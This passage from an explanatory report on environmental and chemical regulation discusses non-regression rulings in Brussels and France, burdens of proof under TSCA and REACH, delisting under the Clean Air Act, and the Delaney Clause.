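The Constitutional Court applied it in 2025 to the low-emission zone in Brussels, which bars older and dirtier vehicles from the region in stages. A stage due in January 2025 excluded "Euro 5" diesel cars, mostly first registered between 2011 and 2015, and some other vehicles. In March 2025, the Brussels parliament gave these vehicles two more years. Four associations and a child with chronic asthma sued. The court suspended the delay in September and annulled it in December.

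Misonne (2026), in *Les arrêts de la Cour constitutionnelle sur la zone de basses émissions*, sets out the court's three steps. The first was to establish that protection had fallen, which required a baseline. The Brussels parliament had tried in October 2024 to postpone the new stage before it began, but the attempt failed because of a drafting error. The court held that the stage had therefore come into force and that its level of protection was the baseline, whatever the parliament had intended.

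The court then considered whether the reduction was significant and, citing research on how air pollution affects vulnerable people, especially children, found that even a two-year delay could seriously damage someone's health. A postponed deadline can therefore count as a regression in Belgium, whereas the US EPA presents its proposed extension for PFOA and PFOS as leaving the drinking-water limits intact.

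To justify the delay, the parliament argued that it protected poorer households, who might struggle to replace a car. The court was not persuaded, because the parliament had not shown that the affected vehicles belonged mainly to poor people, and poor people also suffer most from dirty air. The delay applied to every owner of such a car, rich or poor. As in France, the judges objected to relaxing a rule for everyone because of one group's difficulties.

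### Trade agreements

A trade agreement can include a non-regression clause to stop either side from cutting protection for commercial advantage. Under Article 391 of the 2020 Trade and Cooperation Agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom, neither side may reduce its environmental or climate protection below its level at the end of 2020 "in a manner affecting trade or investment between the Parties". Failing to enforce the law effectively can also count as a reduction.

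The condition about trade excludes many reductions in protection. If Britain let its water companies release more sewage into rivers, the EU would struggle to show any effect on trade, because the companies have local monopolies and hardly compete with anyone in the EU. The EU would have a better case if Britain relaxed an emission limit for steelworks, but it would need to separate the effect of the weaker limit from those of energy prices, exchange rates and everything else that affects steel exports.

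In 2017, a panel decided a labor law dispute under similar wording in the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. It found that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders protecting 74 workers at eight worksites, but the United States still lost. The panel required proof that a failure had given an employer some competitive advantage, and the United States proved this for only one company, which fell short of the recurring pattern the agreement requires. The ruling does not bind a panel under the EU-UK agreement, which does not require a recurring pattern, but a complainant would probably have to address its reasoning about competitive advantage.

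The EU usually presents itself as the party that holds others to such clauses. *When Internal Politics Meet External Duties*, an article in European Papers, argues that the EU is now breaching its own. It cites the delays to the EU's deforestation rules, the dilution of its Nature Restoration Regulation and the "omnibus" changes meant to make European business more competitive. The omnibus changes are part of a wider simplification drive that also led to the 2026 amendment of the EU's AI law.

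A party that cannot prove an effect on trade can instead rely on a neighboring clause. All EU trade agreements since the one with South Korea in 2011 have a chapter on sustainable development, and each chapter has an article on the "right to regulate" that does not mention effects on trade. In the agreements with South Korea and Canada, each party must "seek to ensure" high levels of protection. The paper considers this a weak duty, which almost any effort would satisfy, but argues that a party still breaches it by doing nothing or by moving in the opposite direction. Under the agreements with Ukraine, Singapore and others, the parties "shall continue to improve" their laws. This duty is easier to enforce because a panel can check whether the laws improved.

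The argument is stronger as a reading of the text than as a case likely to win. The same articles recognize each party's right to choose its own level of protection and to change its laws. "High" means above average rather than as high as possible, and nobody has settled what the average is across nearly 200 countries, so the EU could cut protection considerably and still call it high. To rule against the EU, a panel would also have to treat an enacted but inactive duty, or even a draft, as existing protection, because the EU postponed the deforestation rules before they began to apply and legislators diluted the Nature Restoration Regulation mostly before passing it.

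Only a trading partner can bring such a complaint, and several of the EU's partners had asked for weaker deforestation rules because their exporters would bear much of the cost. Under most of these agreements, a panel of experts can only make recommendations, with no follow-up on whether the losing party complies. The agreement with New Zealand also allows trade sanctions for certain serious breaches.

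### Environmental treaties

The Escazú Agreement, which Latin American and Caribbean countries adopted in 2018, covers public access to environmental information, decisions and courts. Article 3 lists non-regression among the principles that are to guide each party in carrying it out, but does not define the term or say what would justify a regression. A citizen whose government narrowed the right to see pollution records could cite the principle when arguing how a more specific duty should be interpreted, but would struggle to win on the principle alone.

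The Paris Agreement requires countries to strengthen their climate commitments, not just maintain them. Every five years, each country submits a pledge to limit its greenhouse gas emissions, and under Article 4(3) each pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the previous one and reflect the country's highest possible ambition. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that countries have limited discretion over what they pledge, that successive pledges must become more demanding over time, and that countries must use due diligence in pursuing them. The opinion is not binding, but national courts can draw on it.

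The Paris ratchet applies to pledges, so a country can comply with it by promising more, even if it then misses its target. A country can also weaken a pledge by changing the figures behind it. Brazil had promised to cut its emissions by 43 percent from their 2005 level by 2030. When it restated the pledge in 2020, it kept the percentage but used a newer estimate of its 2005 emissions, 2.8 billion tonnes instead of 2.1 billion. This raised its 2030 emissions target from about 1.2 billion tonnes to about 1.6 billion. Brazil restored the earlier level in 2023, under a new government.

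### Binding the next legislature

A common objection to ratchets is that one legislature should not bind the next. If voters elect a majority that has promised to relax a rule, a ratchet gives them less say than the voters of an earlier election. It also favors stricter rules, since a majority that wants them faces no such obstacle.

The French statutory principle does not bind Parliament, so the objection is less serious than it would be against a principle that legislators could not override. The Charter does bind Parliament, and it delayed supporters of acetamiprid by about a year and led them to make some concessions on scope and duration. Parliament can still change the law in either direction. LCP's *La proposition de loi LFI visant à interdire l'acétamipride rejetée en commission* reports that a bill from left-wing deputies to undo the 2026 exemption failed in committee that October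 for lack of votes. Treaties bind states in international law, but a government can leave them. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, which ended its duty to submit stronger pledges.

Brussels is a harder case. An elected parliament voted for a short delay, and judges annulled it after examining who owns old diesel cars. That is a question of social policy, on which legislators might expect some deference. The parliament could still have tried a delay limited to low-income owners, supported by figures. If the court had rejected that too, the remaining option would have been to amend the Belgian constitution, which requires a federal election and then a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

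Defenders can reply that weak protection also binds later legislatures, because no vote can quickly remove a persistent chemical from groundwater. French and Belgian courts have used a version of this argument. The Conseil constitutionnel held in 2023 that when legislators adopt measures that could seriously and lastingly harm the environment, they must ensure that meeting present needs does not compromise the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The Belgian court also referred to future generations in the Brussels case. The argument is strongest for lasting damage, and gives less support to locking in a rule whose removal would do little harm, or harm that a later legislature could easily repair.

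The weakness of these principles answers the democratic objection, but it also means they protect less. The sponsors of a constitutional bill in the French Sénat complain that judges still make limited use of the Charter, despite a few well-publicized decisions such as the one on acetamiprid. They want to remove wording that makes its guarantees depend on ordinary legislation. The French and Belgian courts already require something close to the clear justification that Bryner asks for. A legislature can often meet that requirement if it can name who needs relief and for how long, even when the evidence about the hazard has not changed.

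## Who must prove what before a chemical is sold or restricted

A ban on weakening protection has no effect until a government has made a protective rule, and governments have made none for most industrial chemicals. For those chemicals, protection depends on the default, which is whether a company may sell a substance while nobody knows how dangerous it is. The United States changed its default for new chemicals in 2016, and the European Union has had a different system since 2007, so there is now some evidence about the effects of each.

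### The US law of 1976

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) covers industrial and household chemicals, though not pesticides, drugs or food additives. When it took effect, the EPA listed about 62,000 chemicals that were already on the market. The Act grandfathered these chemicals, so companies could go on selling them without producing any new evidence.

To make a company test one of these chemicals, the EPA had to issue a rule and be ready to defend it in court. It had to find that the existing data were inadequate, and that the chemical either "may present an unreasonable risk" or reached people or the environment in substantial quantities. The D.C. Circuit held in 1988 that "may present" required more than a theoretical suspicion, but not proof that the risk was more likely than not. Meeting even this fairly low standard took some evidence about toxicity and exposure, which the tests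 were supposed to supply.

The quantity test avoided this circle but led to other disputes. When the EPA ordered manufacturers to test the chemical cumene, their trade association challenged the agency's emissions figures. According to the summary in ELR's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1990), the Fifth Circuit accepted the estimate of how much cumene leaked into the air but found too little support for the claim that it would reach water. The court generally upheld the rule, which required only that manufacturers find out whether cumene was harmful, but told the agency to explain what it meant by "substantial".

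The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals.

A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before making it and hand over whatever data it had. If the agency did nothing in that time, the company could begin production. GAO found that about 15 percent of these notices contained any health or safety test data. The EPA had taken some action to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals it had reviewed.

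### How the asbestos ban failed

Restricting an existing chemical was harder than ordering tests on it. The EPA had to show that the chemical presented an unreasonable risk, taking into account the cost of regulation, and then control that risk "using the least burdensome requirements". In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned almost all products containing asbestos. Industry sued, and the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

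The court held that the EPA had to consider its options in order, starting with the least burdensome, and work out the costs and benefits of each. The agency had calculated these only for a ban and for taking no further action, and had dismissed milder measures such as warning labels. Suppose the options were a label, a workplace exposure limit, a ban on some products and a total ban. To defend the total ban, the agency would need sound figures for all four. An opponent could win by finding a serious flaw in any one of them or by naming an option the agency had missed.

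The EPA estimated that banning asbestos pipe would save three lives over 13 years at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or at least $43 million per life. The judges remarked that more people would die from swallowing toothpicks in that time than the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save. The EPA replied that the bans would go on saving lives after the 13 years, but it had not estimated how many, and the court would let unquantified benefits decide only close cases. The judges also faulted the agency for giving too little consideration to the dangers of substitutes, including brakes that might stop a car less well.

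Some of these criticisms were fair. A ban can do harm if the replacement is worse, and a regulator should look into that. But asbestos was among the best-studied carcinogens, so if the evidence against it was insufficient, the EPA could hardly expect to do better with a little-studied chemical. TSCA also requires judges to set aside a rule that lacks "substantial evidence in the rulemaking record". The Fifth Circuit quoted this wording again in a later case about the disposal of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial oils. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, describes this standard as more rigorous than the one judges apply to ordinary rules, which was the standard at issue in *State Farm*.

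By GAO's count, the EPA used its power to restrict existing chemicals on only five substances or groups of substances in TSCA's first four decades. These included asbestos and PCBs, and Congress itself had ordered the PCB restrictions. After the 1991 ruling, the EPA did not try again to ban a chemical under this power, and lawyers long regarded TSCA as having no practical force, according to Rothschild (2024).

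### New chemicals after 2016

Congress rewrote TSCA in 2016 with support from both parties. A company must now wait for the EPA to make a finding about a new chemical's risk, so the chemical stays off the market if the agency does nothing.

The Act uses several standards of proof for new chemicals. If the EPA finds that a chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", the company can go ahead. If the agency lacks the information to judge, or finds on incomplete information that the chemical "may present" such a risk, it must issue an order that might require protective equipment or tests, or limit the chemical's uses. If it finds that the chemical does present an unreasonable risk, it must restrict or prohibit it. The strictest standard, "will not present", applies when the agency exempts chemicals from full review, for example because a company will make only small amounts.

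The Act does not attach probabilities to these phrases, and they overlap. Suppose the EPA's scientists estimate a 15 percent chance that a new solvent presents an unreasonable risk. That is too high for "will not present", but it fits both "may present" and, in ordinary English, "not likely". The same estimate could therefore lead to either an order or a clearance for the company, depending on whether officials think they have enough information.

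The EPA has 90 days to review a new chemical and can extend that to 180. GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA usually missed the 90-day deadline. *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says that the number of chemicals awaiting a decision grew from about 200 in early 2021 to about 400 in early 2025. Before 2016, an untested chemical could go on the market if its review was slow. Now a slow review keeps any new chemical off the market, even one that would replace a more harmful chemical. Manufacturers' complaints about this are partly justified, because the older chemical stays on sale during the review.

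### Existing chemicals after 2016

Companies can still sell chemicals already on the market until the EPA restricts them, and the agency still has to show an unreasonable risk. But Congress made restrictions easier to impose. The EPA can now obtain test data by issuing an order, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. It must decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost, and it no longer has to choose the "least burdensome" restriction. If the risk is unreasonable, the agency must regulate "to the extent necessary" to remove it.

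The Act also requires the agency to keep at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way, each with a deadline of three years plus a possible six-month extension. About 42,000 chemicals are in active use, so evaluating them all at a rate of 20 every three years would take about 6,300 years. Nobody proposes to do that, since many are of little concern, but at this rate most grandfathered chemicals will stay on the market without a full evaluation.

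By the end of 2024 the EPA had issued restrictions for five of the first ten chemicals it evaluated under the new law. The first two, for asbestos and the solvent methylene chloride, came in spring 2024, and lawsuits against both ended up in the Fifth Circuit, the court that had decided *Corrosion Proof Fittings*.

Methylene chloride is used in paint strippers and degreasers, and its vapor has killed workers. In 2020, under President Trump, the EPA examined 53 uses and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). The Biden administration replaced these separate findings with a single one for the "whole chemical". The 2024 rule prohibited 40 of the uses (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). For the other 13, it limited methylene chloride in the air workers breathe to an average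 of 2 parts per million over eight hours, compared with 25 under the existing workplace standard.

On September 15, 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit struck down both the rule and the finding of risk behind it. The court held that the EPA must judge each use separately. It also read "to the extent necessary" as a limit on what the agency may do, and found that the EPA had not justified such severe controls for each use. That reading could bring back part of the "least burdensome" test that Congress had deleted, since the EPA would again have to show why milder controls would not be enough.

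The court also rejected the EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. Suppose the air in a workshop contains 20 parts per million of a solvent, the safe level is 2, and a good respirator removes 90 percent. Workers then breathe air at the safe level if they wear respirators and at ten times that level if they don't. Often nobody knows how many workers wear respirators properly, so the result depends on the assumption. The EPA's assumption had left companies to show that workers were protected. The court held that the assumption needed evidence, which put the burden back on the agency.

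By then the EPA was not fully defending its own rule. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025) reports that at the hearing the judges asked about policies the agency had chosen not to defend. The EPA could write a new rule based on separate findings, which it had already made for 47 uses in its 2020 evaluation. But a new rule would take years, and the court was so critical of the agency's methods that the old findings may not be enough.

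The asbestos rule survived because of a different burden of proof. It bans the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported, with phase-out periods, one of which runs until 2037. Chemical associations sued because they thought the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and several health groups sued because they thought it didn't go far enough. Anyone who sues in a federal court must show "standing", meaning an actual or imminent injury that the court could remedy. Judge Engelhardt (2026) dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* on November 19 because none of the challengers had shown standing.

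The chemical associations had written only one sentence about standing and had not shown which companies were their members. Gelman (2026) explains in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that the union described thousands of exposed workers but did not name one. A firefighters' local cited data showing that firefighters get mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, at twice the general rate, but the court still considered its claim of future harm too vague. Everyone who wanted to change the rule lost, so the rule stayed as it was. Gelman notes that this is the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal. The judges did not address whether the EPA had enough evidence for the ban, so the ruling does little to support the agency's other restrictions.

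Three more of the 2024 rules were still in litigation in April 2026, and the EPA had repeatedly extended compliance deadlines for one of them, on the solvent trichloroethylene. *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals* (Borst, 2026) reports another delay in July, to give companies more time to install air monitoring and safety devices. Ten years after Congress removed the main legal obstacle, the new law has restricted few existing chemicals, and some of those restrictions are not yet fully in effect.

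### The 2026 proposals to amend TSCA

Republicans in both chambers of Congress released drafts that would change these burdens again. The EPA must now eliminate an unreasonable risk. The House draft, published in January 2026, would instead have it "minimize, to the extent reasonably feasible," that risk. Latham & Watkins expects this change to bring back arguments about cost like those that defeated the asbestos ban.

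The House draft would also make the EPA disregard any hazard or exposure unless it would "more likely than not" create an unreasonable risk. This could matter a great deal for a chemical with many uses. Suppose a solvent has ten uses, each with an independent 30 percent chance of presenting an unreasonable risk. None would pass the 50 percent test, so the EPA would have to ignore them all. But the chance that at least one presents an unreasonable risk is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent.

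The Senate draft, published in February, focuses on new chemicals and would change less for existing ones. If a company showed that effective exposure controls are widely and routinely used, the EPA would have to presume that workers have them unless it had evidence to the contrary. The House draft would forbid the agency to assume that employers break workplace safety rules. The Senate draft's answer to the respirator problem is more balanced because the company would have to produce some evidence first.

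Supporters of amending the law cite the backlog of new chemicals and argue that the EPA wastes effort on minor risks and duplicates the workplace safety agency's work. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, adds that the EPA's authority to charge companies for its reviews would expire on September 30, which gave both parties a reason to negotiate. Environmental and health groups opposed both drafts. In August more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the Act, warning that children would be exposed to more toxic chemicals, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

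The two sides are partly arguing about different chemicals. The backlog is a reason to speed up decisions on new chemicals, perhaps with more staff, but it doesn't explain why the EPA should need stronger evidence to restrict chemicals that people have used for decades. The House draft now has little chance because Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, as Aidala (2026) reports in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*. The Senate draft's sponsors had at least been looking for Democratic votes.

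### The European Union's REACH regulation

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, took effect in 2007. It divides the burden of proof differently at the registration, authorization and restriction stages.

Under REACH's principle of "no data, no market", anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it by filing information about its hazards with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Larger quantities require more tests. REACH applied this to existing substances too, but gave companies until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register them, depending mainly on the quantity. Companies have now registered more than 20,000 substances, whereas TSCA had led to required tests on fewer than 200 in about 30 years.

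German authorities reported in 2018 that about a third of the files they had checked for substances made in the largest quantities (1,000 tonnes a year or more) broke the rules on at least one type of hazard data. They could not easily judge many of the others, because the company had argued that it could skip a test or use results from a similar substance. ECHA checks that a file is complete before it issues a registration number, but it examines the quality of the contents later, and only for some files. When it finds a gap, it asks for the missing data, and the company can usually keep selling the substance while it produces them.

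Registration therefore gives companies the burden of production (they have to submit data) but not the burden of persuasion (they don't have to convince anyone that the substance is safe).

Authorization goes further, but only for a short list of substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer. After a set date, a company may use a listed substance only with permission from the European Commission. To get it, the company must show either that it controls the risk adequately or that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

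The EU's courts have enforced this burden. In 2016 the Commission authorized a company to supply lead chromate pigments, used in yellow and red paints, although it was unclear whether safer pigments could replace them in every use. Sweden sued, and the General Court annulled the authorization in 2019. It held that an applicant has not met its burden if doubts remain about whether alternatives exist, and that the Commission must then refuse authorization. The EU's highest court upheld that result in 2021.

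But the pigments stayed on the market for most of that time. Under REACH, a company that applies early enough may keep using the substance until the Commission decides, so even an applicant with a weak case can gain several years. Refusals have been rare. Companies filed so many applications for hexavalent chromium compounds that the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction to replace authorization.

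The authorities bear the burden of proof for a restriction. A member state or ECHA must show that a substance poses an unacceptable risk that requires action across the EU. Two ECHA committees then assess the proposal, and the Commission and member states decide. The regulation gives the committees at most 12 months, but large cases take much longer. The Commission asked for a restriction on microplastics added to products in November 2017 and adopted it in September 2023, with transition periods running until 2035 for some products. Five countries proposed restricting PFAS in January 2023, and ECHA planned for its committees to finish their opinions at the end of 2026.

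In 2020 the Commission promised to revise REACH. It later discussed several ideas, including registrations that expire after ten years and a power to revoke registrations with inadequate data. Either would give companies a stronger reason to file good data the first time. The Commission planned to publish a proposal in 2022 but postponed it. In 2025 its internal review board gave the draft impact assessment a negative opinion, and the Commission missed its next deadline for the proposal, at the end of that year. At the start of 2026, the division of burdens under REACH was still the original one.

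### What moving the burden has achieved

REACH shows fairly clearly that requiring companies to produce data as a condition of sale yields far more data than requiring a regulator to justify each test. How much this has improved safety is harder to judge, because the data must be good enough to use and someone must then act on them. In the EU, acting on them usually means restricting the chemical. The authorities still carry the burden of proof for restrictions, and progress is slow.

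Who benefits from delay can matter as much as who bears the burden of proof. An applicant for an EU authorization has to prove its case, but if it applied in time, it can keep using the substance while it waits. In the United States, a company with a new chemical cannot sell it until the EPA decides. The American company therefore has a strong reason to send complete data quickly, while the European one can keep using its substance during a long argument about alternatives. For the burden on applicants to have its full effect, a legislature would also have to decide what happens to the product during the review, perhaps by letting permission lapse after a fixed period.

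Grandfathering favors old chemicals over new ones. If a manufacturer invents a safer replacement for methylene chloride, the replacement has to wait for the EPA's approval while methylene chloride, now free of the 2024 rule, remains on sale for many uses. Companies have built factories around existing products and people depend on them, which can justify easier treatment, but people are also already exposed to them. REACH gave existing substances up to 11 years to meet the same data requirements as new ones, which was slow but eventually ended the exemption. The United States has left existing chemicals on the market by default and evaluates them a few at a time.

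## What it takes to remove a substance or an industry from a regulated list

Unlike a grandfathered chemical, a substance on a regulated list stays restricted until somebody makes a case for removing it. The Clean Air Act's program for toxic air pollutants allows delisting if the evidence of safety is good enough. The Delaney Clause, a 1958 provision of US food law, bars any additive that causes cancer in animals, even if the risk to people is negligible.

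### Two tests for air pollutants

Between 1970 and 1990, the EPA listed only eight toxic air pollutants. Congress thought this far too slow, and in 1990 it wrote a list of 189 into section 112 of the Clean Air Act. The EPA had made no finding of harm for most of them.

Anyone may petition the EPA to change the list. The tests in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* are:

| To add a substance | To remove a substance |
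|---|---|
| Its emissions "are known to cause or may reasonably be anticipated to cause adverse effects" | There is "adequate data" to determine that its emissions "may not reasonably be anticipated to cause any adverse effects" |

The tests for adding and removing a substance are nearly opposites except for the words "adequate data", which create most of the ratchet. A solvent whose long-term effects nobody has studied therefore stays on the list if it is already there and off it if it is not.

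Other provisions add to the asymmetry. When the EPA reviews the list on its own initiative, it can add a substance that "may present" a threat. Nobody can challenge an addition in court until the agency sets emission standards for the substance. But the law also protects petitioners. The EPA must decide on a petition within 18 months, may not refuse one solely for lack of staff or money, and must remove a substance that passes the test.

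According to the Federal Register's *List of Hazardous Air Pollutants, Petition Process, Lesser Quantity Designations, Source Category* (2004), the EPA can accept some doubt about a substance's toxicity if exposure is very low, or about exposure if toxicity is low. The petitioner still has to fill any critical gap in the data.

Since 1990, the EPA has removed four substances from the list of hazardous air pollutants and added one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026). It removed caprolactam in 1996, a group of surfactants in 2000, the solvent EGBE in 2004, and the solvent MEK in 2005. In 2022 it added another solvent, 1-bromopropane, more than ten years after New York State and a trade group for makers of competing solvents had petitioned for the listing.

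So the harder test has produced more changes than the easier one. The numbers are small, and Congress had already listed the obvious candidates, so this is only weak evidence that the wording of a test matters less than whether somebody has the money and the motive to use it. People who live near a plant that emits an unlisted solvent often lack the money and motive that the makers of a listed one have.

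### One in a million

Under Section 112, the EPA sets emission standards industry by industry. It must list every industry that includes "major sources", which are sites that emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. To list such an industry, the EPA therefore needs evidence of how much its sites emit, but not evidence that the emissions pose a risk.

Removing an industry from the list takes a great deal of evidence about risk. If the industry's emissions can cause cancer, the EPA must determine that no plant in it creates a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million for the person most exposed. The EPA must also determine that no plant's emissions exceed a level that protects the public from other health effects "with an ample margin of safety", and that no plant's emissions will harm the environment.

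Suppose an industry has 200 plants. At 199 of them, the most exposed neighbor has a lifetime cancer risk of 0.2 in a million, but at the last one it is 3 in a million. That one plant makes the whole industry fail the test.

The test is also much stricter than what the EPA requires of plants that remain in the program. When the agency reviews the risk remaining after an industry has installed its controls, it must eliminate risks above 100 in a million and has discretion over those between 1 and 100 in a million. A plant that creates a risk of 50 in a million might comply with the law even though that risk is 50 times the limit for taking its industry off the list.

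The test is most practical for an industry with few plants. One industry the EPA has removed is uranium hexafluoride production, a step in making nuclear fuel that very few American plants have ever done.

### The removal of power plants

Congress treated power plants separately. It told the EPA to study the health hazards from their emissions and to regulate the plants under section 112 only if the agency found this "appropriate and necessary". The study was due in 1993 and appeared in 1998. In December 2000, the EPA made that finding, citing mercury in particular, and listed coal- and oil-fired plants.

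In March 2005, under a new administration, the agency reversed that finding and took the plants off the list. It then created a national cap on mercury from coal-fired plants under another section of the Act, with a voluntary system for trading allowances. New Jersey, other states and environmental groups sued.

In *New Jersey v. EPA* (2008), the D.C. Circuit struck down both the removal and the cap. The EPA conceded that it had never made the findings that section 112 requires for removing an industry. It argued that it didn't need them, because the plants did not belong on the list once regulation was no longer "appropriate and necessary". The judges wrote that this argument "deploys the logic of the Queen of Hearts", because it replaced the statute's text with the agency's wishes.

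The EPA also claimed an inherent power to correct its own mistakes. The court agreed that agencies can normally reverse themselves, and that the EPA could have done so at any time before it listed the power plants. But Congress had limited that power for listed industries by writing a removal test, and if the EPA could ignore the test for power plants, it could ignore it for every other industry. The EPA said it had skipped the test in earlier removals, which suggests that a removal test does little unless somebody sues to enforce it. The court answered that earlier violations did not excuse this one.

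The judges did not decide whether mercury from power plants was dangerous, or whether the cap would have controlled it. Removing the cap left existing plants with no federal mercury limit. In a comment on the case, Morales expected legal uncertainty to delay any interim controls. The EPA did not issue new standards until early 2012.

The test limits when an industry can be removed from the list, but it doesn't determine how strict the standards must be. The Congressional Research Service reports that the EPA repealed a rule in its Mercury and Air Toxics Standards in 2026, and that the Senate declined to take up a resolution against the repeal.

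Individual plants also faced a ratchet under a 1995 policy known as "once in, always in". A plant that had become subject to the standards for major sources had to keep meeting them even if its emissions later fell below the 10- and 25-ton thresholds. The EPA withdrew the policy in 2018. In 2024 it restored a version for seven especially persistent pollutants, which Congress repealed in 2025. Supporters of the repeal said plants would have more reason to cut emissions if doing so could release them from the standards. Opponents said the rule kept plants from increasing their emissions again. Both effects are plausible. If falling below the threshold frees a plant from the standards, a plant emitting 12 tons has a reason to cut to 9, but one that the standards have already brought down to 2 tons could go back up to 9.

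### The Delaney Clause

In the 1950s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, remain in food. Representative James Delaney thought this had opened the door to carcinogens. "That door should be slammed shut and locked," he told a House hearing. Congress put his wording into the food additives law of 1958 and a similar clause into the color additives law of 1960.

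The FDA may use its judgment about whether a test is appropriate and whether it shows that an additive causes cancer in people or animals. Once the FDA decides that an additive causes cancer, the additive is legally unsafe at any dose. The government argued at the time that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen. Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible, said that if scientists ever found a way, his department would ask Congress for the power to set one, because the clause did not give it that power.

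The clause covered more substances as science advanced, although its wording stayed the same. A cosmetics trade association that was fighting it in court counted four known human carcinogens in 1958. By 1978 it counted 37, along with more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. Chemists also learned to detect traces in parts per billion and then parts per trillion. Those traces mattered because the term "food additive" includes any substance that can reasonably be expected to end up in food, such as the minute amounts of a plastic bottle that end up in the drink inside it.

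Officials responded by interpreting the law more flexibly. For instance, the FDA approved the dye Green No. 5 although it contained traces of a carcinogen, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. A federal appeals court upheld the approval in 1984. *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, by Cooper, the FDA's chief counsel from 1977 to 1979, describes a series of such steps from the early 1970s, which made the agency more confident in calculating risks and using the results to decide cases.

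### Risks too small to matter

In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although it had found that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and proposed to exempt any risk below one in a million.

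In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected the exemption "with some reluctance". It accepted that the risks were trivial. By the industry's figures, a person who eats one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a mold toxin, every 250 days runs a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, nine times the risk from the red dye. But Congress had considered and rejected proposals to let officials tolerate small amounts of a carcinogen.

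The risks from the two dyes differed widely, though both were called "trivial". If 200 million people used each dye for life, the worst-case estimate would be about 0.01 cancers from the orange dye and about 22 from the red.

The judges also saw that the clause could make people less safe. It applies only to cancer, so a manufacturer that has to give up a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk may switch to one with a one-in-10-million risk of death from another cause. In the clause's defense, they noted that legislators saw little value in dyes and so may have thought the public would lose almost nothing if a harmless one were banned. That is a reasonable argument for a full ratchet on lipstick colors, but a much weaker one for products that people need.

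Before there was evidence that the pesticides benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin caused cancer, the EPA approved them for uses that left residues in processed food. In 1988 it concluded that they did cause cancer, but it kept the approvals because it considered the risk negligible. The Ninth Circuit set that decision aside in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), holding that the Delaney clause applies "regardless of the degree of risk involved". New evidence that a pesticide caused cancer could therefore end such an approval automatically, even if there was also evidence that the risk was tiny.

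The clause covered a pesticide residue only if processing concentrated it above the level allowed in the raw crop. It could perversely ban a pesticide of minute risk from tomato paste because the residue built up there, yet allow a more dangerous one that did not build up. The National Academies' *The Current System Theory and Practice* attributes such problems to the interaction of two statutes and to the growth of information about pesticides.

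The Los Angeles Times' *Court Bans 4 Chemicals From Processed Foods* (1992) reported that the ruling could affect dozens of pesticides. The EPA moved slowly. GAO found in 1994 that the agency had proposed to revoke the processed-food approvals at issue in the case but had not yet revoked the matching approvals for raw food, even though its own policy required it to.

Congress finally removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which applied one standard, a reasonable certainty of no harm, to residues in both raw and processed food. The clause still applies to dyes and other food additives, although several newspapers wrote that the act had abolished it. Turner, a lawyer who had written a well-known book criticizing the FDA, disputed those reports.

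### Red No. 3

The dye Red No. 3 had been legal in American food since 1907. In 1990 the FDA banned it from cosmetics because it had caused thyroid tumors in rats, but still allowed it in food and in drugs that people swallow. The Delaney Clause left the FDA no discretion once it had found that an additive caused cancer, yet the food approval lasted another 35 years and ended only after consumer and health groups petitioned against it in 2022.

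The FDA revoked the approval in January 2025. Its order in the Federal Register (2025) says that the dye causes cancer in male rats "through a rat specific hormonal mechanism". A mechanism specific to rats would normally be a reason to think people are safe, but under the clause it made no difference, and the FDA (2025) described the revocation as "a matter of law". Manufacturers have until January 2027 to remove the dye from food and until January 2028 to remove it from drugs.

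Shaheen expects companies to challenge the order by arguing again for a minimal-risk exception, now that *Loper Bright* has ended judges' deference to agencies. That change seems unlikely to help them much. In 1987 the FDA itself wanted the exception, and it lost even though judges then deferred to agencies, because the court thought the statute was clear.

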